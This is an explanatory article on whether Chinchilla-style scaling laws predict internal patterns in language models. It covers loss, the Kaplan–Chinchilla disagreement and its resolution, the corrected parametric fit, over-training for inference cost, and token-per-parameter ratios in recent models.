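# Do Chinchilla-style scaling laws predict the emergence of more complex internal patterns in language models?

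## What do scaling laws measure, and what counts as an internal pattern?

A scaling law for language models is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used in training. The best-known laws of this kind come from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who concluded that as a developer's computing budget grows, model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. It is much less clear whether such formulas also predict what goes on inside a model, including what information it encodes and what computations it performs on that information. The formulas contain no terms for either.

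### Loss and perplexity

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text.

The score for this is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate": look up the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average. With some invented probabilities the sum looks like this:

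| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The average is 2.00, in units called nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 7.4, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If more training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10, the loss falls to 1.77 and the perplexity to 5.8, even though "chocolate" may still not be the model's top guess. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257-token vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) would have a loss of 10.8.

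Loss can fall only to a minimum above zero, because people who write "I really like" go on in many ways. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, a 2024 comparison of model designs, notes that most scaling formulas after 2020 therefore include a constant for this irreducible loss, which researchers interpret as the entropy (built-in unpredictability) of natural text.

Good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent, since a code can use fewer bits for whatever a predictor assigns high probability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes this equivalence central to the case for tracking AI progress by perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that this loss does not depend on later reinforcement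 learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two assistants built from the same pretrained model therefore have the same pretraining loss, even if their later training differs greatly.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and the power law

The formulas have three inputs. Parameters (N) are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Tokens (D) are the word pieces that the model processes in training. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and it follows approximately from the other two. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process one token, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, 4N. That makes 6N per token and C ≈ 6 × N × D for the whole run. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion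 tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimate leaves out the operations that increase with the length of text the model processes at once, which were a small share of the total for the models in the study.

With plenty of data, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss depends on parameters as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes it as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and going from 100 million to 1 billion lowers it from 2.83 to 2.38. Because the exponent is small, halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters by this formula. Data and compute also follow power laws, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

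The exponents describe measurements on particular models and text, and the constant 8.8 × 10¹³ has no deeper meaning, since it changes with the vocabulary. Conclusions drawn from such fits can also change. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* describes the best-known case, in which the 2020 study implied that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the Chinchilla study implied C^0.50. There is also no agreed explanation of why loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) treats the question as open. The formula was fitted to data without assuming any internal mechanism, so no such mechanism can be derived from it.

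### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Researchers who study model internals most often use the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This list is a running state called the "residual stream". Each layer in turn takes its input from this state and adds its result back in. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. At the end, the model converts the state into probabilities for the next token.

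A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from one token position to another. The second, the MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately.

Elhage and colleagues studied stripped-down versions of this design to see what each layer makes possible. With no layers, a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention heads lets it combine the current token with one earlier token. Models with two layers develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it then. If a story introduces a Velma Okoro and later reaches the word "Velma", an induction head raises the probability of "Okoro", even if the name never occurred in training. This takes two layers because a head in an earlier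 layer must first mark each token with the identity of the token before it, so that a head in a later layer can search for that mark.

The mark in that example is a representation, a pattern of internal activity that a model uses to encode a piece of information. The two heads together form a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. "Internal pattern" here covers both representations and circuits.

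Researchers often look for representations with a probe, a simple classifier or formula trained on a model's internal activity to test what information it can recover. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026), small transformers with about 142,000 parameters learn to predict the next letter from a random process that moves among three hidden states and emits A, B or C at each move. The best possible predictor has to track how probable each hidden state is, given the letters so far. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, tries to reconstruct those three probabilities from the activity in the transformer's last layer, and its average error measures how cleanly the network encodes them. A successful probe shows that the information is there in a readable form, but to test whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activity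 and see whether the output changes.

### Loss, tasks and internal patterns

As models grow, they may change in their loss, their performance on downstream tasks (tests of ability such as answering questions or writing code), and their internal patterns. Chinchilla-style laws predict the loss. According to *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), scaling research as a whole has measured almost only behaviour.

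Pretraining loss is an indirect measure even of task performance, because it averages over all kinds of text, while a task depends on particular answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that the loss on a question's correct answer has the same mathematical form as pretraining loss but a different value, because loss varies from document to document. Pretraining loss can therefore fall smoothly while "emergent abilities" appear, which are abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

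A model's loss also depends on both its accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that answers two-way questions with the same confidence every time. Under the paper's formula, for example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always puts 99% probability on its choice has a loss of 0.93. A model that is right 70% of the time and always puts 70% on its choice has a loss of 0.61. The less accurate model has the lower (better) loss because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes.

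In real models, pretraining loss seems to be a good but imperfect guide to ability, and a better one when the pretraining data stay the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models in five groups. Within each group, the models share a family, size and tokens-per-parameter ratio and differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results on reasoning tasks after further training, but in three groups some models with lower loss did worse. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that training set-ups with similar loss on the same pretraining data also have similar losses on many downstream tests. The findings can be reconciled because they use different measures, accuracy after further training in the first paper and loss on downstream tests in the second.

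Inferring internal patterns from loss is harder because loss depends only on a model's outputs. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate, until the loss was almost as low as it could go. Most of the models were trained to fill in masked words. Among models with nearly the same loss, larger ones did better on downstream tasks, and accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped improving. The differences also appeared with linear probes, so they lay in the representations themselves.

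Liu and colleagues also offer a thought experiment in which a large network reproduces a small one exactly by copying its parameters and setting the rest to zero. The copy would have the same loss and no better representations. Training the large network does not produce such a copy, but the reason lies in the training algorithm and cannot be inferred from the loss value. The experiment is limited because models of real text were nowhere near their lowest achievable loss, which Liu and colleagues say was computationally infeasible to reach. It shows that loss need not determine internal patterns, but not how closely the two are related in practice.

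Loss and internal patterns may be tied rather closely in some cases. In Farrugia-Roberts's transformers, prediction loss (minus its floor) and probe error fell together during training, both roughly as power laws. This is very direct evidence that an internal pattern can follow a scaling curve, but it has large qualifications. The result is a correlation, and only the amount of training varied, not the number of parameters. Also, when one run continued to 100 million steps, the probe error started rising at around 50 million and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was settling on an encoding close to the ideal one but not identical to it, since a finite transformer cannot express the ideal exactly. A probe measures distance from a target the researcher picked, and the network may be converging on a slightly different one.

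Such work measures the structure directly instead of inferring it from loss. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also measures structure directly, using "Rosetta Neurons", neurons that different models have in common, and fits separate scaling laws to them.

### What it would mean to predict a pattern

A claim that scale predicts an internal pattern could be about whether the pattern will form, at what model size or point in training it will form, or what kind of pattern it will be. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

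The architecture can be used to predict whether induction heads will form, without a loss curve. In the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, they develop only when there are at least two layers. The loss curve is a poor guide to the effects of depth. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide network of 6 layers reached a loss within 3% of a narrow one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. A circuit that needs ten layers in sequence could exist only in the deeper network, yet the formula for L(N) gives nearly the same loss for both. The formula does break down for models with fewer than two layers, which also cannot form induction heads. This suggests that the missing circuit may be the cause, but the coincidence alone cannot show that it is.

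A pattern may form at different times in networks with the same architecture. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examines small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical problems that includes combining rotations. All of the networks used a version of one general algorithm, but those with the same architecture could learn different sets of representations, and those that learned the same set could learn them in different orders. A forecast of timing would then have to give probabilities across many training runs.

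In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the standard warning that networks trained on the same data can form different kinds of internal pattern. They trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Some networks placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles (the "Clock" algorithm). Others used the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle (the "Pizza" algorithm), and some ran several procedures in parallel. Small changes to the settings or to the random starting values were enough to switch the algorithm.

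*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how deep that difference goes. It finds that, despite their neuron-level differences, Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders. It is hard to determine in general whether two networks use the same algorithm because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, one algorithm can correspond to many circuits and one circuit to many algorithms. A prediction about what kind of pattern networks will learn therefore has to state how finely it describes the pattern. For example, it could be very likely that certain networks will learn some version of the remainder method even when the chance that they will learn the Clock is close to 50%.

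## What did the Chinchilla experiments find about parameters and data?

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to divide it between parameters and tokens. Compute (C) is related to parameters (N) and training tokens (D) by C ≈ 6 × N × D, so doubling the size of a model halves the amount of text it can process for the same compute. The Chinchilla study found that the best split is about 20 tokens for every parameter, when most large developers had been using fewer than two.

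### Large models and little text

Before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and found that large models reach a given loss after fewer tokens than small ones. They concluded that the way to reach a low loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. A developer with a hundred times more compute would therefore make the model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text.

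Kaplan and colleagues saw that this could not continue indefinitely. Extended far enough, their formula for loss against compute predicts lower losses than their formula for loss against data allows with so little text. The two curves cross near a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language. In hindsight, the curves may cross simply because their recommended amount of text grew too slowly.

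Developers built their models accordingly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists the largest models of the time, most of which had trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, is in the last row.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
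| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### Three ways to find the best split

Before building Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate from these runs how best to split a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens.

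One method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixes the model size and varies the length of training. The researchers trained four models at each of a range of sizes up to 10 billion parameters, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. Each run gives a curve of loss against the compute used so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and number of training tokens. They then fitted power laws to these points and found that the best model size and the best number of tokens both grow as C^0.50, where C is compute.

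The equal-compute method fixes the compute budget, C, and varies the model size. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving the smaller models more tokens so that every run used the same amount of compute. At each budget, the final loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest have processed too little text. A parabola fitted to each curve locates the size with the lowest loss. Across budgets, this optimal size grows as C^0.49 and the matching number of tokens as C^0.51. This is the most direct of the methods because it hardly depends on assumptions about the shape of the loss function. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated it on two other datasets, and the exponent for parameters was 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

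Their remaining method fits a single formula to the final losses of all the runs and calculates the best split from it. The exponents were 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, which looks like good agreement with the other two. Small differences in an exponent grow over many orders of magnitude, however, and the numbers of tokens that the methods recommend are far apart for large models:

| Parameters | Fixed sizes | Equal compute | Single formula |
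|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter summarises the results from two methods, one that fixed model sizes and one that compared models trained with equal compute. The fitted formula gives a ratio that rises from 27 tokens per parameter to 94 as models get larger, and no one explained why for two years.

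### The formula and its optimum

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

and Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have and which does not depend on N or D. A / N^α is the penalty for a finite model, because a transformer with N parameters falls short of the perfect predictor however long it trains. B / D^β is the penalty for finite training, because a model trained for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text falls short of the best its N parameters could do. With the published exponents, using ten times as many parameters divides the model penalty by 2.2, and using ten times as many tokens divides the training penalty by 1.9.

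*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares the two penalties to the limits of a telescope, with model size as the aperture and the amount of training as the exposure time. A wider aperture or a longer exposure brings out finer detail, and a scaling law describes the rate at which one can substitute for the other.

The exponents are much larger than the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for parameters. Much of the difference is because their formula had no constant term E, so a small exponent had to describe the whole loss instead of only the part that can shrink. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows this effect on six Pythia models, where leaving out the constant changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

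To find the best split for a given budget, suppose that a developer makes the model 1% larger. The number of tokens must then fall by about 1%, because N × D has to stay at C / 6. The model penalty shrinks by about α% of itself and the training penalty grows by about β% of itself. At the best split these changes cancel, so

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Replacing D with C / (6N) and solving for N gives

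N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β)), where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β))

and D is whatever remains, (C / 6) / N. The best model size depends on compute through the exponent β / (α + β). If α is larger than β, the training penalty is the slower of the two to shrink, and the best number of tokens per parameter rises with the budget. If β is larger, it falls.

When the exponents are equal, N and D both grow as C^0.5. The condition for the best split also becomes A / N^α = B / D^α, which rearranges to

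D / N = (B / A)^(1/α)

Compute has cancelled out of the formula, so the same ratio of tokens to parameters is best for every budget. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) calculate that with α at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A, because 20^0.35 is 2.85.

This explains why the ratio could be constant, but it is a poor way to calculate the ratio from fitted constants. The published A and B are almost the same, so equal exponents would imply about one token per parameter. But the fitted exponents differ, and when N and D are in the billions, even a small gap between α and β changes the ratio enormously.

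### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used 5.76 × 10²³ operations, about 190 times the largest budget in the equal-compute experiment. The three methods put the best model for that budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of the range and trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the formula gives these losses for the two models:

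| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Model penalty, 406.4 / N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Training penalty, 410.7 / D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

In the formula, cutting the model to a quarter of its size raises the loss by 0.031 and the extra text lowers it by 0.088, so the predicted perplexity falls from 7.3 to 6.9. By the 6 × N × D estimate, Chinchilla's run used about 17% more compute than Gopher's, although Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. The formula predicts that this much extra compute lowers the loss by only about 0.006.

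Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues advise some caution about this result, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages. They put more weight on downstream tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Gopher averaged 54.4% and Chinchilla 65.1%.

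Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the MMLU subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. It also did worse on four BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. These few results from two models are weak evidence of a pattern, but they fit the later suggestion that different skills have different optimal balances of parameters and data.

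The balance of parameters and tokens also doesn't explain the whole improvement. Chinchilla had a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which stored the parameters at higher precision, and a slightly different tokeniser and mix of text. In tests on models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, changing the optimiser alone improved the results. Each of the large models was also trained only once. A smaller experiment controlled for more of these factors. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each and the same ratio of depth to width. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's recommendation, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

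### The error in the parametric fit

With the published constants, the formula predicts that a smaller model than Chinchilla, trained on more text, would perform better for the same compute budget, because Chinchilla's penalty for limited training text is about twice its penalty for limited model size. Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to project an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while their other methods supported roughly 70 billion.

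Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the problem came from the fitting. The original losses were not public, so they reconstructed the data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. This gave them 245 runs, and they excluded five with unusually high losses. They then repeated the fit and found several problems with the published one.

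The fitting program had stopped too early. It searches for the constants that minimise a measure of error over all the runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. This made the values so small that the remaining improvements fell below the program's threshold for stopping. A lead Chinchilla author later confirmed this. The same fault explains why the paper gave an implausibly narrow range for the model-size exponent, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

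The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone inflates the part of the predicted loss due to limited training data by about 13%.

The corrected fit is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

In the corrected fit, the exponents are almost equal, and the best model size grows as C^0.51, in line with the other two methods. For Gopher's budget, the original unrounded constants give an optimum of 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter, close to Chinchilla's own values. The disagreement between the methods therefore came from a numerical error in the original fit.

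The corrected formula also predicts a smaller gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. It gives 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap of 0.026, whereas the published constants gave 0.057. Both gaps are very small, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU.

Loss also changes little near the optimal model size. By the corrected formula, a model of 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would have a loss only 0.003 higher than the best model for the same compute. A developer can therefore depart from the ideal size by almost a factor of two with little increase in loss when there is another reason to, such as the cost of running the finished model.

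The individual constants remain uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the standard error of B at 1,293, more than half the value of B. Many combinations of B and β fit the runs about equally well, and the optimal split varies much less across them than either constant does.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan's team mostly to the learning rate, which sets how much a model adjusts at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's team used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for all models and took losses from partway through. The learning rate is still high at that stage, so the loss is worse than that of a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this had distorted the estimates for shorter training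 and contributed to the advice to favour model size. They also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

Later work mostly attributes the difference between the two results to how parameters and compute were counted, rather than to learning-rate schedules. Every language model has an embedding table, which holds a starting list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N and the compute estimate because the trends looked cleaner without it, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it.

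Whether to count the embedding table hardly matters for a large model but matters a great deal for a small one. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* estimates the size of the table from the designs of the Chinchilla models. By its formula, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has 4.7 million embedding parameters, and one with 10 million non-embedding parameters has about 10 million embedding parameters. Between these two models, Kaplan's N, which excludes embeddings, grows tenfold, while the total grows only 3.5-fold. At a billion parameters the table adds less than 5%. Leaving it out therefore overstates how steeply model size grows at the small end, which is where Kaplan's models were.

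To test whether this is enough to explain the disagreement, the paper generates artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, and analyses them without counting embeddings. The best model size then seems to grow as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, although the formula used to generate the curves has it growing as about C^0.5. The same thing happened with five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, where the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect, in the opposite direction to the one Hoffmann and colleagues expected.

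Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and then corrected three causes of its disagreement with Chinchilla. Kaplan's count left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's final state into probabilities over the vocabulary. The warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, was too long. The optimiser's settings needed tuning separately for different model sizes. With all three corrected, their results were in excellent agreement with Chinchilla's, and they too found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

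Kaplan's warm-up was too long for small models. It lasted 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should have finished training after 1 billion tokens.

The explanations overlap, since the last layer and the embeddings both scale with the vocabulary. Barkeshli and colleagues further support the view that how parameters are counted matters most. In two-layer transformers, they found exponents of 0.74 for parameters and 0.39 for tokens when they excluded embeddings from the parameter count, and nearly equal exponents when they included them, without changing the learning-rate schedule. They suggest that the other factors may matter more in deeper models. On present evidence, Kaplan's measurements were mostly sound, and the mistake was to extend a trend from models so small that embeddings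 made up a large share of their parameters.

### How far the 20-to-1 result can be trusted

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper do not match the sizes that a standard formula gives for the models' published designs. The mismatch averages 7.4% and reaches 15.2%. They repeated the fit with the listed sizes, with the standard formula's sizes, and with sizes from a modified formula that reproduces most of the listed ones. The best ratio stayed at around 20 tokens per parameter in every case. With the standard formula's sizes, it fell by about 0.6 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.2 for the listed sizes.

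They then distorted the sizes on purpose, in four ways, to see what it would take to break the result:

- Multiplying every size by the same factor left the ratio constant across budgets but changed its value. If every count were twice the true one, the best ratio would come out at about 10.
- Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48. The ratio then rose or fell with compute instead of staying flat.
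- Exaggerating or compressing the differences between small and large models also tilted the ratio.
- Random errors mainly widened the uncertainty, by about a factor of ten at the extreme, and pushed the estimated ratio upwards.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can continue to rely on Chinchilla. That seems fair for errors of a realistic size, but some of the distortions they tested may help explain Kaplan's different result. Leaving out embeddings roughly amounts to subtracting from the parameter counts, as one of their tests did. If α were 0.20 and β about 0.37, the best model size would grow with compute as C^0.65, approaching Kaplan's exponent of 0.73. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also depends partly on what one counts as a parameter. Because every test used the same training runs, none of them can show that the ratio holds for other data or model designs.

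There are also doubts about the formula, which assumes that the training penalty shrinks at the same rate in every model. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the Chinchilla data for each model size and found exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with about a sixth of the single formula's error. Separate curves should fit better because they have many more constants, but a small neural network trained to predict the losses also beat the formula, with about half its error on runs held back for testing. They recommend abandoning the formula, which they say has no strong theoretical basis. Their neural network still gave nearly the same best split as the formula, with exponents of 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens.

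In their preliminary results, a different way of setting a model's initial values and learning rates made the best size grow only as C^0.42, which is a more serious problem for the constant ratio. If this holds for larger models, the fixed ratio comes from the usual training recipe and is not a general property of language models.

A formula can also fit the runs it was based on well and still predict other runs badly. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, so the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs with a fixed ratio of D to N and tested them on other ratios. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the Chinchilla formula averaged 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50. Newer formulas can do better than either. *Skaling* (2026) combines elements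 of both, and on one collection of runs its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. For the furthest extrapolations in that collection, the two formulas' errors were nearly equal.

### What the formula contains

All of these disputes are about how accurately the formula predicts its one output, the loss, from its two inputs, N and D. Its five constants summarise everything else about a training run, including the kind of text, the optimiser and the network's design, and they are the same for every model in the fit.

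The formula, like Kaplan's, ignores depth, so it would predict the same loss for a model with 70 billion parameters and half of Chinchilla's 80 layers. It can also predict the same loss for models of different sizes. With the corrected constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla would match its loss after 3.6 trillion tokens, using about 30% more compute. The equation has no term for abilities or mechanisms, so it can't predict whether the two models would learn the same facts or use the same circuits.

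Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss may hide changes in what a model can do, just as smooth growth in an economy's total output can hide which technologies are behind it.

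## When does the 20-to-1 ratio stop being the best choice?

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, assuming a particular mix of data and enough text that the model never trains on any of it twice. This ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the finished model. Few developers now work under all of these conditions. If a model will be used heavily, it makes sense to train a smaller one on more text. If text is scarce, a larger model with fewer tokens per parameter is the better choice. Improving the data or the training recipe can lower the loss at any ratio.

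### The cost of running a model

Processing a token takes about 2N operations in use, a third of the 6N that it takes in training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the Chinchilla calculation. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least total compute:

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

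The model half of Chinchilla's size that matches its predicted loss with more text costs more to train but less to run:

| | Chinchilla | Half-size model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 35 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 3.65 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 104 |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Total after 1 trillion tokens of use | 7.3 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
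| Total after 10 trillion tokens of use | 19.9 × 10²³ | 14.7 × 10²³ |

After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model has used less total compute, counting training, than the larger one. At 10 billion tokens a day, that takes a little over eight months. Training a model on more than the compute-optimal number of tokens is called over-training, even though its loss is still falling.

In an example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer saves 17% of the total compute. If a model will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, Chinchilla's ratio remains close to the best.

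These savings depend on the formula holding far from 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test this. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter in their smallest model, which had 150 million parameters, but they tested larger models only up to 1,000. A formula fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the extra text would help at higher ratios. The half-size model in the table may therefore need more training than the formula predicts, and more use before it saves anything overall.

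Small models have a further advantage when a developer lets a model attempt each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model use about as much compute as one by a 10-billion-parameter model, and if the small model succeeds 20% of the time, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 106 models and gave each the same compute for answering. The best choice shifted to much smaller models, trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. They then built over-trained models to test this, and these did better than compute-optimal ones. However, all of the models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and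 its measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, whereas in practice someone has to be able to identify the right attempt.

### Ratios in recent open models

Most of these ratios come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of models with published weights or training details:

| Model | Year | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
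| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | over 110 | over 2,400 |

The last row combines two sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, and *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports that it was pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens.

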